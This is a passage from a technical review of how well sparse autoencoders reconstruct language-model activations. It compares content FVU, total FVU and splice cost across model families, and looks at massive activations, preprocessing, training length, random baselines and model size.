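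$$\frac{\mathrm{FVU_{content}}}{\mathrm{FVU_{total}}} \approx \frac{1}{1-w_1}.$$

In GPT-2, PC1 holds 96.85% of the variance, so the formula predicts that content FVU will be about 32 times total FVU. The measured values are 0.141 and 0.0044, a ratio of 32. In Qwen 2.5 7B, PC1 holds 99.888% of the variance. Total FVU is 0.00037, which looks like near-perfect reconstruction, but content FVU is 0.330, about 890 times as high.

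Delisle and Tan overwrote the PC1 component to test whether it carries much information about the text, which would be a reason to keep it in the score. Replacing it with its average over all tokens raised Llama 3.1 8B's loss from 2.60 to 4.61 nats, so the model depends on the component. Replacing it with its average at the same token position left the loss at 2.60, so in Llama PC1 mostly marks the start of the text for later layers. GPT-2 and both Gemma models gave similar results. But with the position average, loss still rose from 2.58 to 4.44 in Qwen and from 2.97 to 3.27 in Pythia-6.9B. In those two models the extreme values also occur on tokens whose position is hard to predict.

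PC1's share of the variance also depends on depth. In Pythia-160M, it is 10% after the first block, about 93% in the middle of the network and 45% after the second-to-last block. In Pythia-1.4B, it is 93% in the middle and 11% after the last block. Total FVU is therefore especially sensitive to massive activations at the middle layer.

### Three scores and three rankings

The table gives three scores for each model, with its rank among the nine in brackets. Lower is better throughout.

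| Model | Width | PC1 share | Total FVU | Content FVU | Splice cost (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 81.9% | 0.0204 (7) | 0.113 (1) | 0.176 (8) |
| GPT-2 small | 768 | 96.9% | 0.0044 (2) | 0.141 (2) | 0.081 (2) |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 93.1% | 0.0103 (5) | 0.149 (3) | 0.159 (7) |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 96.2% | 0.0086 (4) | 0.227 (6) | 0.108 (5) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2,304 | 77.6% | 0.0467 (8) | 0.208 (4) | 0.089 (3) |
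| Qwen-2.5-7B | 3,584 | 99.9% | 0.0004 (1) | 0.330 (9) | 0.115 (6) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 3,584 | 69.3% | 0.0667 (9) | 0.217 (5) | 0.080 (1) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 96.7% | 0.0083 (3) | 0.255 (7) | 0.089 (4) |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 95.5% | 0.0128 (6) | 0.284 (8) | 0.238 (9) |

The models' rankings by total FVU, content FVU and splice cost are almost unrelated. Qwen is first by total FVU but last by content FVU, and Gemma-2-9B is last by total FVU but first by splice cost. The rank correlation is −0.33 between total and content FVU, −0.08 between total FVU and splice cost, and 0.15 between content FVU and splice cost. Only GPT-2 has the same rank on all three.

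Total FVU is the least useful of the three for comparing families, because it mostly reflects how much variance PC1 explains. The two Gemma models rank last on it largely because their massive activations are weaker.

The splice costs come from one autoencoder seed and about 18,000 predictions per model, so the tiny gap between Gemma-2-9B and GPT-2 is not meaningful. The model families' tokenizers produce similar numbers of tokens from the same text. One sample of WikiText passages came to 12,831 tokens for GPT-2 and 14,160 for Qwen, with the other families in between, so measuring splice cost in nats per passage instead of nats per token would shift a comparison by about 10% at most.

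### Models of equal width

Six of the models form three pairs of equal width. Delisle and Tan do not pair them this way, so the comparison is an interpretation of their table.

The pairs also show the effect of PC1 bypass, the remedy that Delisle and Tan propose for massive activations. They subtract the mean and the PC1 component from each activation, train the autoencoder on what remains, and add both back to its output. The later layers of the subject model then receive the exact PC1 component, and the autoencoder does not need features to represent it.

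| Width | Model | Content FVU | Content FVU with bypass | Splice cost | Splice cost with bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | GPT-2 small | 0.141 | 0.137 | 0.081 | 0.074 |
| 768 | Pythia-160M | 0.149 | 0.147 | 0.159 | 0.147 |
| 3,584 | Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.330 | 0.218 | 0.115 | 0.065 |
| 3,584 | Gemma-2-9B | 0.217 | 0.215 | 0.080 | 0.078 |
| 4,096 | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.255 | 0.243 | 0.089 | 0.086 |
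| 4,096 | Pythia-6.9B | 0.284 | 0.278 | 0.238 | 0.213 |

GPT-2 and Pythia-160M differ by 6% in content FVU. Llama and Pythia-6.9B differ by 11%, although Llama has gated MLPs, RMSNorm and grouped-query attention and Pythia-6.9B has none of these. Qwen's content FVU is 52% higher than Gemma's under the standard recipe, but with bypass the gap shrinks to 1% and the order of their splice costs reverses.

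The change in Qwen comes from how a TopK autoencoder uses its 64 active features. A standard autoencoder rebuilds PC1 from many features that each point partly along it and whose other components cancel out. On tokens with extreme values, it uses about 63 of the 64 features for this in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen. On ordinary tokens, it uses about 3 in GPT-2 and 1 in Pythia-1.4B, but 27 in Qwen, which leaves little more than half for content. Bypass uses one extra number per token, the PC1 coefficient, but cutting the active features to 63 to compensate kept 99.4% of Qwen's improvement.

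The share of features in regular use also differed between dictionaries of the same nominal size. The Qwen and Gemma-2-9B dictionaries each had 14,336 features, but only 36% of Qwen's were active on more than about one token in a thousand, compared with 67% of Gemma's. Bypass raised Qwen's share to 53%.

The near tie between Qwen and Gemma may still overstate Qwen's fidelity. On a smaller validation sample, Qwen's content FVU with bypass was 0.202 over all tokens but rose to 0.236 when Delisle and Tan excluded tokens with extreme norms. Those tokens apparently keep a lot of easily reconstructed variance even without PC1. Gemma-2-2B's FVU barely changed, from 0.195 to 0.196. Delisle and Tan did not repeat the test on Gemma-2-9B, so the tie may not hold when extreme tokens are excluded.

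Under this recipe, model size affects content FVU with bypass far more than model family does. The pairs differ by 1% to 15%, while going from width 768 to 4,096 at a fixed L0 raises FVU by about 80%.

### Why a small gap does not rule out an effect of architecture

The gap between two released models is the sum of the effects of every difference between them, so large effects can cancel. With bypass, Gemma-2-9B's content FVU is 0.003 below Qwen's. This could happen if neither architecture nor training mattered, or if Gemma's extra normalization raised content FVU by 0.040 and its distillation lowered it by 0.043.

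When the autoencoder is retrained with different seeds, GPT-2's content FVU has a standard deviation of 0.0003, which is too small to explain its advantage of 0.008 over Pythia-160M. However, the comparison includes only one trained copy of each subject model, so the advantage could still be due to chance variation in GPT-2's own training.

The size of the gap between two models also depends on the score. GPT-2 and Pythia-160M have similar content FVU, but splicing raises Pythia's loss twice as much. Splicing raises Pythia-6.9B's loss 2.7 times as much as Llama's. Errors of similar size evidently harm the two Pythia models more, perhaps because the errors fall in directions that their later layers rely on. These splice gaps do not establish an effect of architecture either, since the paired models also differ in their training.

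Finally, each pair was measured at only one layer, with one dictionary size and one L0. In a separate ten-seed experiment on GPT-2, Delisle and Tan lowered median content FVU from 0.149 to 0.131 by doubling the dictionary size, and to 0.113 by doubling L0 instead. Both changes are larger than the gap between GPT-2 and Pythia-160M, so the ranking of two families could easily reverse at other settings if their FVU changes at different rates.

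Which model has the lower error can change with the layer. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* also applied one recipe to several families, as a baseline for a more compact autoencoder. It used 64 active features, a dictionary eight times the model's width and 200,000 training tokens from the Pile. Two of the models it tested, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-1B, have a width of 2,048. About a third of the way through each network, Qwen had the lower error, 0.489 against 0.568. At roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the depth, Llama had the lower error, 0.499 against 0.591. These errors are the length of the error vector divided by the length of the activation, averaged over tokens, so they are not comparable with FVU. The reversal is still informative because the paper used the same measure at both depths.

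### Start tokens and passage length

Llama's and Gemma's tokenizers add a special start token to every passage by default, while those of GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen do not. Delisle and Tan kept each model's default. They then measured how PC1's share changed when they excluded the first position and all special tokens, and when they omitted the start token for Llama and Gemma.

| Model | Start token | PC1 share, all tokens | PC1 share, first position and special tokens excluded |
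|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | None by default | 96.7% | 3.9% |
| Pythia-160M | None by default | 92.4% | 88.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | None by default | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Added | 96.6% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Left out | 98.2% | 91.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Added | 76.5% | 14.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Left out | 8.8% | 8.7% |

In GPT-2, the massive activations occur almost entirely on the first token, whatever that token is. In Pythia and Qwen, they also occur on later tokens. The share of tokens with extreme norms fits this pattern: passages average about 77 tokens, so GPT-2's 1.4% is about one token per passage and Pythia-1.4B's 2.9% is about two.

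Without a start token, Llama's massive activations move to other tokens and remain just as dominant, while Gemma's nearly disappear. The start token also affects the comparison between Llama and Qwen, which have similar designs. Llama's extreme values appear to stay in one place when it has its usual start token, unlike Qwen's, but Llama looks much more like Qwen when the token is removed. A good part of the apparent difference between these two families therefore comes from their tokenizers' conventions for start tokens.

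Excluding the first position would also reorder the models by total FVU. If content FVU stayed the same on the remaining tokens, GPT-2's total FVU would rise from 0.004 to about 0.135, because PC1 would no longer dilute the error. Pythia-160M's would rise from 0.010 to about 0.018. GPT-2's total FVU would go from less than half of Pythia's to more than seven times as high, with no change in how well either autoencoder reconstructs content.

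Passage length has a similar effect, because first positions make up a smaller share of the tokens in longer passages. Delisle and Tan evaluated one released autoencoder for Pythia-160M at two lengths. With 128-token passages, its total FVU was 0.024 and its content FVU was 0.194. With 2,049-token passages, total FVU was 0.119, five times as high, while content FVU fell slightly to 0.178.

### Preprocessing in released autoencoders

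Teams that release autoencoders handle massive activations differently, often before training begins. Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, a public set for Llama 3.1 8B, both exclude special tokens. Gemma Scope's training text comes from a mix like Gemma 1's pretraining data. OpenAI's autoencoders for GPT-2 subtract the mean of each activation's coordinates from that activation, then scale it to length 1. Qwen Scope, a set for the Qwen 3 models, dropped activations with extreme norms from training but did not publish the cutoff.

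Delisle and Tan ran some of these autoencoders on WikiText. The rows below are for layers near the middle of each network, and each shows the smallest dictionary they tested at that layer, at the lowest L0 they tested for that dictionary.

| Release | Subject model | Features | L0 | Total FVU | Content FVU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-2 small | 32,768 | 32 | 0.177 | 0.182 |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma-2-2B | 16,384 | 42 | 0.245 | 0.305 |
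| Gemma Scope | Gemma-2-9B | 16,384 | 35 | 0.249 | 0.386 |
| Llama Scope | Llama-3.1-8B | 32,768 | 32 | 0.371 | 0.378 |
| Qwen Scope, all tokens | Qwen3-8B | 65,536 | 50 | 0.225 | 20.8 |
| Qwen Scope, extreme tokens removed | Qwen3-8B | 65,536 | 50 | 0.329 | 0.337 |

Gemma-2-9B ranks well ahead of Llama by total FVU but slightly behind it by content FVU. Qwen Scope's autoencoder was trained without the extreme tokens, so it reconstructs them very poorly, and its content error over all tokens is 21 times the content variance. Removing 0.8% of the tokens lowers this ratio to 0.337. The score of OpenAI's GPT-2 autoencoder also depends on the space in which it is measured. Its content FVU is 1.03 times its total FVU after normalization and 10.9 times its total FVU in the original activations.

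Preprocessing affects some families more than others, so applying the same method to every model would not remove its influence on the comparison. Delisle and Tan compared several methods within their own recipe. In GPT-2, content FVU stayed between 0.133 and 0.138 with raw activations, bypass, OpenAI-style normalization and whitening, which rescales the activations so that all directions have similar variance. In Qwen 2.5 7B, it was 0.196 with whitening, 0.201 with bypass, 0.323 with raw activations and 0.474 with OpenAI-style normalization. The range for Qwen alone is wider than the range across all nine models under the standard recipe.

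The autoencoder's own training text also matters. Delisle and Tan trained autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B on WikiText, and these had a content FVU of 0.208 on held-out WikiText. A Gemma Scope autoencoder one layer earlier scored 0.257, even though it had more features and a higher L0. This gap is larger than any between width-matched families with bypass, though the training text may not explain all of it because the autoencoders also differ in type.

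### Text, and the shape of the activations

WikiText is closer to some models' training data than to others'. OpenAI excluded Wikipedia pages from GPT-2's training data, while the Pile, on which Pythia trained, includes them. Meta and Google describe their training data only in broad terms. The two narrowest models, GPT-2 and Pythia-160M, both have a loss of about 3.95 nats per token on WikiText, so familiarity with Wikipedia has no clear effect on their losses. But Gemma-2-9B has a loss of 2.88, higher than the 2.51 of the smaller Qwen-2.5-7B. Delisle and Tan did not repeat the comparison on other text, so it is unknown how much the fidelity figures would change.

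Other work suggests that they could move considerably. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, measured how many dimensions a model's activations really use. They took the singular values σ of a large matrix of centred activations, which give the spread in each principal direction, and computed the effective rank:

$$p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}, \qquad \text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big).$$

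The effective rank is *d* if the activations spread equally in all *d* directions, and 1 if they vary along only one. In the middle layer of Qwen3-8B, whose width is 4,096, the residual stream had an effective rank of 3,140 on Chinese text and 2,000 on code. Changing only the text therefore lowered the effective rank by about a third.

Wang and colleagues' main finding is a pattern shared by GPT-2, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen 3. The outputs of attention blocks had an effective rank of about 60% of the width, while MLP outputs and the residual stream were closer to 90%. They traced part of the difference to the attention block's output matrix, which shrinks some directions further. The pattern held with and without grouped-query attention and with different position encodings, so they suggest that it may be a property of attention itself.

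The figures for individual models vary more. The table gives them as a share of model width for four middle layers, measured on SlimPajama, a public mix of web text, code and scientific papers.

| Model | Width | Attention outputs | MLP outputs | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 768 | 67% | 92% | 85% |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 57% | 77% | 86% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2,560 | 65% | 88% | 91% |
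| Qwen3-4B | 2,560 | 44% | 58% | 39% |

GPT-2 and Pythia-160M have nearly equal effective rank in the residual stream, and nearly equal content FVU. Pythia-2.8B and Qwen3-4B have the same width, but their residual-stream effective ranks differ widely, and Qwen3-4B's is lower than that of its attention outputs. Wang and colleagues excluded activations with very unusual norms, so massive activations are not an obvious explanation.

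Effective rank does not determine fidelity, because activations can span every dimension even when each one is a sum of a few features. Delisle and Tan compared their autoencoders with a reconstruction from 64 fixed principal components. The fixed components left 54% of GPT-2's content variance unexplained and 44% of Pythia-160M's, so Pythia's activations are easier to compress into a few fixed directions. Yet the autoencoders, which can use different directions for each token, did slightly better on GPT-2 than on Pythia.

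Rank can still affect fidelity through the autoencoder's training. In the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, with 32,768 features and an L0 of 64, Wang and colleagues found that 55% of the features were dead on attention outputs, compared with 8% on the residual stream. They then restricted the initial feature directions to the dimensions that the attention outputs use most. At an L0 of 50, this reduced the number of dead features from about 16,100 to 4 and the normalized error from 0.334 to 0.317. They describe the link between low rank and dead features as a correlation with an unknown mechanism. The improvement does show that random initialization, which is standard in most recipes, can work less well for some activations. Two families could therefore differ in fidelity under one recipe only because it suits one of them better.

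## How fidelity changes when the architecture stays the same

Models of equal width from different families differed by 1% to 15% in content FVU under Delisle and Tan's recipe with PC1 bypass. Whether that gap is large depends on how much fidelity varies among models that share a design. Researchers have some measurements of how fidelity varies with training length, model size and depth, but almost none for training data, tokenizer or the subject model's random seed.

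### Training length

Most of the evidence on training length comes from crosscoders. A crosscoder is an autoencoder that reads activations from several sources at once, such as several checkpoints of one training run, and describes them with a common set of features. Each checkpoint *c* has its own encoder and decoder matrices, but a feature's activation *f* is the same for all of them. Training minimizes

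$$\sum_c \lVert x_c-\hat{x}_c\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_c\sum_i f_i\,\lVert W^{c}_{\mathrm{dec},i}\rVert,$$

where the second term is a sparsity penalty.

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, trained crosscoders with 16,384 features on the middle layers of three models with about a billion parameters each: Pythia-1B, OLMo-1B from the Allen Institute for AI, and BLOOM-1B, a multilingual model from the BigScience collaboration. Each crosscoder trained on 400 million tokens of text resembling its subject model's training data. The table gives the splice cost at each checkpoint, averaged over three crosscoder seeds, and labels each checkpoint by the number of tokens the subject model had trained on.

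| Model | Checkpoints | L0 | Splice cost at each (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 1B, 4B, 286B | 215 | 0.03, 0.16, 0.54 |
| Pythia-1B | 4B, 286B | 190 | 0.15, 0.48 |
| OLMo-1B | 4B, 33B, 3,048B | 225 | 0.12, 0.18, 0.43 |
| OLMo-1B | 33B, 3,048B | 182 | 0.16, 0.35 |
| BLOOM-1B | 6B, 55B, 341B | 118 | 0.13, 0.20, 0.22 |
| BLOOM-1B | 55B, 341B | 96 | 0.18, 0.18 |

The three models differ in design, and their crosscoders were trained on different text, so only comparisons within a model are informative. In Pythia and OLMo, splice cost rises steeply with training. In the first row, it rises by 0.38 nats between Pythia's last two checkpoints, more than twice the widest gap among the nine models in Delisle and Tan's comparison, although L0 was also much higher here. In BLOOM, it hardly changes after 55 billion tokens.

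Splice cost can rise without reconstruction getting worse. Bayazit and colleagues attribute the low splice costs at early checkpoints to the high loss of the original models, since a model that predicts poorly has less predictive ability to lose. An untrained Pythia model gives every token nearly the same probability whichever activation the later layers receive, so even a useless autoencoder would have a splice cost near zero. At 128 million tokens, the earliest Pythia checkpoint they used, splice cost rounds to 0.00.

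The crosscoder may also weight the checkpoints unequally, because its loss adds squared errors and checkpoints with larger activations count for more unless the researcher rescales them first. The added loss depends on which checkpoints are paired. For BLOOM's 55-billion-token checkpoint, it is 0.29 nats when paired with the 6-billion-token one, at an L0 of 112, but 0.18 nats when paired with the final one, at a lower L0. Training a separate autoencoder on each checkpoint and measuring its content FVU would show how much of the increase comes from reconstruction.

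Delisle and Tan report content FVU for a crosscoder on two checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B, steps 71,000 and 143,000 (the final step). Each Pythia step contains 2,097,152 tokens, according to *Transformer verbatim in-context retrieval across time and scale* (2024), so the model had been trained on about 149 billion tokens at the first checkpoint and 300 billion at the second, or 105 and 212 per parameter. Content FVU was 0.283 with PC1 bypassed at both checkpoints, compared with 0.275 for a crosscoder given two identical copies of one checkpoint's activations.

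Pythia-1.4B's activations were therefore probably about as easy to reconstruct halfway through training as at the end. But the figure pools both checkpoints, so if the first was easier to reconstruct, that could offset the fidelity lost by making two different models share features.

These results are also the best available evidence on overtraining, which means training far past the rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter, or 20 billion tokens for a model with a billion parameters. OLMo's checkpoint at 33 billion tokens is only slightly past that amount, while its last checkpoint, at 3,048 billion, is about 150 times that amount. Splice cost more than doubled between the two. The crosscoder had no dead features for the pair of checkpoints at 4 and 33 billion tokens, but 425 for the pair at 33 and 3,048 billion. Bayazit and colleagues link dead features to large differences in training between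 the paired checkpoints, so the increase may reflect the pairing more than overtraining.

Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training, so a checkpoint from partway through a run differs from a model whose training ended at that point. OLMo at 33 billion tokens therefore differs from OLMo at 3,048 billion tokens in both the amount of training and the stage of the learning-rate schedule.

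Llama 3.1 8B trained on far more tokens per parameter than Pythia-6.9B, yet splicing in an autoencoder degraded it less than half as much. If longer training generally worsens this degradation, training length cannot explain Llama's advantage and would make it look smaller. The advantage could come from architecture, data or another difference between the models.

### Features keep changing after benchmark scores level off

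A model's activations can change a lot with little effect on its test scores. In Pythia-1B, accuracy on subject–verb agreement rose from near chance at 128 million tokens to above 90% at 4 billion, then stayed roughly level. But Bayazit and colleagues found features that mattered for agreement at 286 billion tokens and not at 4 billion. Early features tended to respond to particular word fragments, such as "-ans", while later ones responded to grammatical classes, such as nouns formed from verbs.

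Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, found a similar progression with a series of ordinary autoencoders, mainly on a 410M Pythia model. They distinguish token-level features, which respond to one token, from concept-level features, which respond to related tokens. To see when a feature forms, they took the 25 text positions that activate it most strongly at the end of training. At every earlier checkpoint *t*, they then computed

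$$M(t) = \overline{\mathrm{sim}}(\text{top positions at } t) - \overline{\mathrm{sim}}(\text{random positions}),$$

where each term is the average cosine similarity between pairs of activations. Token-level features typically scored high from the first checkpoint. Concept-level features started lower and rose gradually before levelling off. The directions of features continued to drift even after their meanings had settled, and stabilized only late in training.

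Xu and colleagues' method would need a change to measure fidelity over time. They start each autoencoder from the one trained on the previous checkpoint, which cuts the training needed for each later autoencoder to less than a twentieth. This works because small changes in the subject model's weights change its activations only slightly. But the autoencoders for late checkpoints inherit all the earlier training, so a fall in FVU over the series could come from that extra training rather than from changes in the subject model. Training every autoencoder from scratch for the same number of steps would remove this difference in training.

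*Learning to Read Out* (2026) also follows dictionaries across training, using 32 checkpoints per Pythia run and checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B. Its dictionaries describe the unembedding matrix, which turns the final activation into a score for each token, so they do not measure how well an autoencoder reconstructs activations.

### Untrained models as a control

An untrained model has the same architecture as its trained counterpart, so comparing the two shows how much of a fidelity score depends on training. For Pythia-160M, Delisle and Tan measured the share of activation variance along PC1 in the trained model and in three untrained models with different random seeds.

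| Place in Pythia-160M | PC1 share, trained | PC1 share, untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 5.0% | 4.5–4.9% |
| Layer 2 | 59.4% | 3.9–5.0% |
| Layer 6 | 92.4% | 3.8–4.4% |
| Layer 9 | 78.1% | 4.1–4.6% |
| After final normalization | 6.0% | 3.9–4.1% |

The dominant direction in the middle of the network does not appear in freshly initialized weights, so it comes from training, although the architecture may make it possible.

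PC1's share of the variance strongly affects total FVU. Suppose that, in both the trained and the untrained model, an autoencoder reconstructs PC1 perfectly and leaves 15% of the content variance unexplained. Content makes up 7.6% of the total variance in the trained model and about 96% in the untrained one, so total FVU would be 0.15 × 0.076 = 0.011 and about 0.15 × 0.96 = 0.144, respectively. Training alone would change total FVU by a factor of about 13, even though the autoencoder reconstructed content equally well in both models.

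Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on both kinds of model. They used Pythia models from 70M to 6.9B parameters, with 32 active features, a dictionary 64 times the model width and 100 million tokens of web text. They compared five versions of each model:

| Version | Token embeddings | Other weights |
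|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Step 0 | Pythia's original random values | Pythia's original random values |
| Re-randomized | Random, with the trained matrix's mean and variance | Random, with each trained matrix's mean and variance |
| Re-randomized except embeddings | Trained | Random, with each trained matrix's mean and variance |
| Noise control | New random vector at every occurrence of a token | Trained |

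In many settings, the autoencoders reconstructed the randomized models about as well as the trained ones, measured by explained variance and by the cosine similarity between activation and reconstruction. They often did far worse on the noise control, where a token has no consistent vector. The result held on Pythia-160M for dictionaries from 16 to 128 times the width, with either 16 or 32 active features.

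The step-0 models resembled the trained ones less than the re-randomized models did, especially at larger sizes. Heap and colleagues suggest this is because re-randomizing preserves the scale of the trained weights, while the step-0 weights have their initial scale. The scale of the weights, which training changes, may therefore affect autoencoder scores even when the weights contain no learned structure.

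Heap and colleagues' score includes PC1, so similar explained variance can hide a difference in how well the autoencoders reconstruct content. If PC1's share were 92.4% in a trained model and 4% in a random one, an explained variance of 98% in both would mean a content FVU of about 0.26 in the trained model and 0.02 in the random one, so the random model's content would be far easier to reconstruct. Whether this happened depends on the length of Heap and colleagues' text passages and on how re-randomized weights behave, which may differ from the ordinary initialization used in Delisle and Tan's untrained models.

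### Why random models are easy to reconstruct

A simple explanation is that an untrained transformer mostly passes on the identity of its input token, so an autoencoder can succeed by giving each common token its own feature. Heap and colleagues' dictionaries were large enough for this. Those for Pythia-160M had 49,152 features, 64 times the model's width, and the model's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens. Features from the randomized models did tend to respond to one or a few tokens, while features from the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers.

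Heap and colleagues discuss two more general mechanisms. The first is that language is already sparse, and random layers preserve the sparsity. Suppose an input *x* is a sum of a few active features *z*, with directions in the columns of a matrix *D*, plus some noise ε. Multiplying by any weight matrix *W* gives

$$Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon.$$

The directions change, but the same few features are active, so a sparse description still fits. This argument holds exactly only for linear layers. In a small example with three sparse features in two dimensions, the structure also appeared to persist after a random MLP with a nonlinearity.

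The second mechanism is that random networks make their inputs sparser. Heap and colleagues fed a random two-layer MLP either sparse synthetic data or Gaussian noise with the same mean and standard deviation. As expected, autoencoders could describe the sparse inputs much more easily than the noise. The MLP's outputs, however, were almost equally easy to describe in both cases, which suggests that the random MLP creates some apparent sparsity whatever its input. Pretrained word vectors also became easier to describe after passing through a random MLP. Heap and colleagues leave open which mechanism matters more in a full transformer.

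Heap and colleagues also discuss a conflicting result from earlier work on transformers trained on chess, where autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. They reply that how rare a word is relates to its meaning, while a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare. The earlier work also measured whether features matched known properties of the board, which is a stricter test than reconstruction.

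Some measurements do separate trained from random language models. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) measures how features before a computation affect features after it, using the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of output features with respect to input features. The Jacobians of trained models were always substantially sparser than those of random ones. Jacobian sparsity measures structure in the computation, which FVU doesn't capture because it measures only how well a sparse sum fits the activations.

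Untrained models are useful for comparing architectures because they cannot differ in training data or training length. Two designs could be initialized in the same way and compared directly. But the result might not hold for trained models, because training creates most of the variance that total FVU measures and replaces many token-level features with more abstract ones.

### Data and tokenizer

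EleutherAI trained every main Pythia size twice, once on the Pile and once on a version with near-duplicate documents removed. Both models in a pair have the same architecture and were trained on the same number of tokens, so comparing autoencoders trained on each would isolate the combined effect of deduplication and the extra repetition needed to reach that number with a smaller corpus.

Autoencoders exist for both the standard and deduplicated versions of Pythia, but the studies covered here do not compare the two versions at the same model size. Xu and colleagues used the deduplicated 410M model. Delisle and Tan used the deduplicated version at 70M and the standard version at 160M, 1.4B and 6.9B, so their smallest Pythia model differs from the others in training data as well as size.

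Two suites vary the training text or the tokenizer much more widely. DataDecide, from the Allen Institute for AI, contains models of one design trained on 25 corpora, at sizes up to a billion parameters and with three random seeds. TokSuite varies only the tokenizer.

| Suite | What varies | Evidence on autoencoder fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia and its deduplicated version | Duplicate documents in the corpus | Autoencoders on both, but no matched comparison |
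| DataDecide | Training corpus | None in the paper introducing it |
| TokSuite | Tokenizer | None in the paper introducing it |
| PolyPythias | Random seed of the subject model | None in the paper introducing it |

DataDecide, TokSuite and PolyPythias make the test possible but don't report its result. DataDecide would be especially useful for comparisons between families, because if changing the corpus alone moved content FVU by 10%, most of the gaps between families of equal width could be due to corpus differences.

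TokSuite could also test whether a larger vocabulary needs a larger dictionary, as it should if many features correspond to single tokens. A dictionary of 49,152 features could have one feature for nearly every entry in Pythia's vocabulary, but for only about a fifth of the 256,000 entries in Gemma 2's. Rare tokens contribute little to the average error, so the effect could be small. Researchers would also have to decide whether to train each autoencoder on the same number of tokens or the same amount of text.

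### Random seeds

Changing the autoencoder's seed has little effect on fidelity in most models. Under Delisle and Tan's standard recipe, the standard deviation of content FVU across seeds was 0.00015 in Pythia-1.4B and 0.0003 in Gemma-2-2B, both below 0.2% of the mean. In Qwen-2.5-7B it was 0.0084, or 2.6% of the mean. PC1 bypass reduced Qwen's figure to 0.0006, so most of its variation came from how the autoencoders handled massive activations.

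Changing the random seed alters an autoencoder's features far more than its fidelity. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, changing only the seed, and found that they shared just 30% of their features. Many different sets of features can evidently reconstruct the same activations about equally well, so stable fidelity does not imply that an autoencoder has found a unique set.

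The subject model's seed is a separate source of variation, and its effect on fidelity is unknown. PolyPythias provides nine more training runs, each with its own seed, for five Pythia sizes from 14M to 410M parameters. Training one autoencoder on each of the ten 160M models would show how widely content FVU varies when the design, corpus and training length are all fixed.

The answer would help interpret the small gaps in the previous section, such as the 0.008 difference in content FVU between GPT-2 and Pythia-160M. If retraining either model with a new seed changed its content FVU by a standard deviation of 0.006, the difference between two single models would have a standard deviation of 0.006 × √2, or about 0.0085. Chance alone would then typically produce a gap of about 0.008.

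### Model size at a fixed number of active features

Model size has a much larger measured effect than seed. Gao and colleagues trained autoencoders on OpenAI models of several sizes that shared GPT-4's architecture and training setup. With 32 active features, larger subject models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error, and their error fell more slowly as the dictionary grew.

The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted for GPT-4 shows what a slower fall means in practice. At a fixed *k*, the part of the error that depends on dictionary size *n* is proportional to

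$$n^{-\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = 0.017 + 0.042\ln k.$$

With 32 active features (*k* = 32), α is 0.163, so halving this part of the error requires a dictionary about 71 times as large. If α were 0.12 in some larger model, the dictionary would have to be about 320 times as large. With 128 active features, GPT-4's α rises to 0.221 and the factor falls to 23. A larger model's disadvantage therefore depends on how many features the researcher allows to be active.

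The publicly available Pythia models show the same trend. Under Delisle and Tan's recipe, content FVU rises from 0.113 at 70M parameters to 0.284 at 6.9B. The dictionary grows from 2,048 to 16,384 features across this range, but *k* stays at 64, so the active features make up a smaller share of the width in larger models.

Keeping *k* proportional to width, or keeping the dictionary at the same absolute size, would be an equally defensible way to match the autoencoders. Nobody has run these versions across Pythia with this recipe, but Delisle and Tan's experiments on GPT-2 allow a rough estimate. Besides the doublings described in the previous section, they halved each setting. Content FVU rose from 0.149 to 0.183 with half as many active features, and to 0.176 with half the dictionary. Across all these runs, each doubling of *k* multiplied content FVU by 0.76 to 0.81, and each doubling of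 the dictionary multiplied it by 0.85 to 0.88.

Applying these factors to Pythia gives the last two columns:

| Model | Width | Content FVU, measured (*k* = 64, dictionary 4*d*) | Estimate with *k* = *d*/8, dictionary 4*d* | Estimate with *k* = 64, dictionary 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 0.113 | 0.113 | 0.07–0.08 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 0.149 | 0.13 | 0.10–0.11 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 0.227 | 0.13–0.15 | 0.19–0.20 |
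| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 0.284 | 0.13–0.15 | 0.28 |

Measured content FVU rises by a factor of 2.5 from the smallest model to the largest. It would rise by only about 10% to 35% if *k* were proportional to width, and about fourfold if the dictionary size were fixed. These estimates are approximate because they assume that Pythia responds to *k* and dictionary size as GPT-2 does, including well outside the range tested on GPT-2. The direction of each change is more certain than its amount, because extra active features help the wide models and extra dictionary features help the narrow ones.

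### What the size trend consists of

Delisle and Tan's baseline of 64 fixed principal components left 34% of the content variance unexplained in Pythia-70M, 44% in the 160M model, 66% in the 1.4B and 74% in the 6.9B. On the same activations, the autoencoders' content FVU was about 35% of the baseline's in the three smaller models and 38% in the largest.

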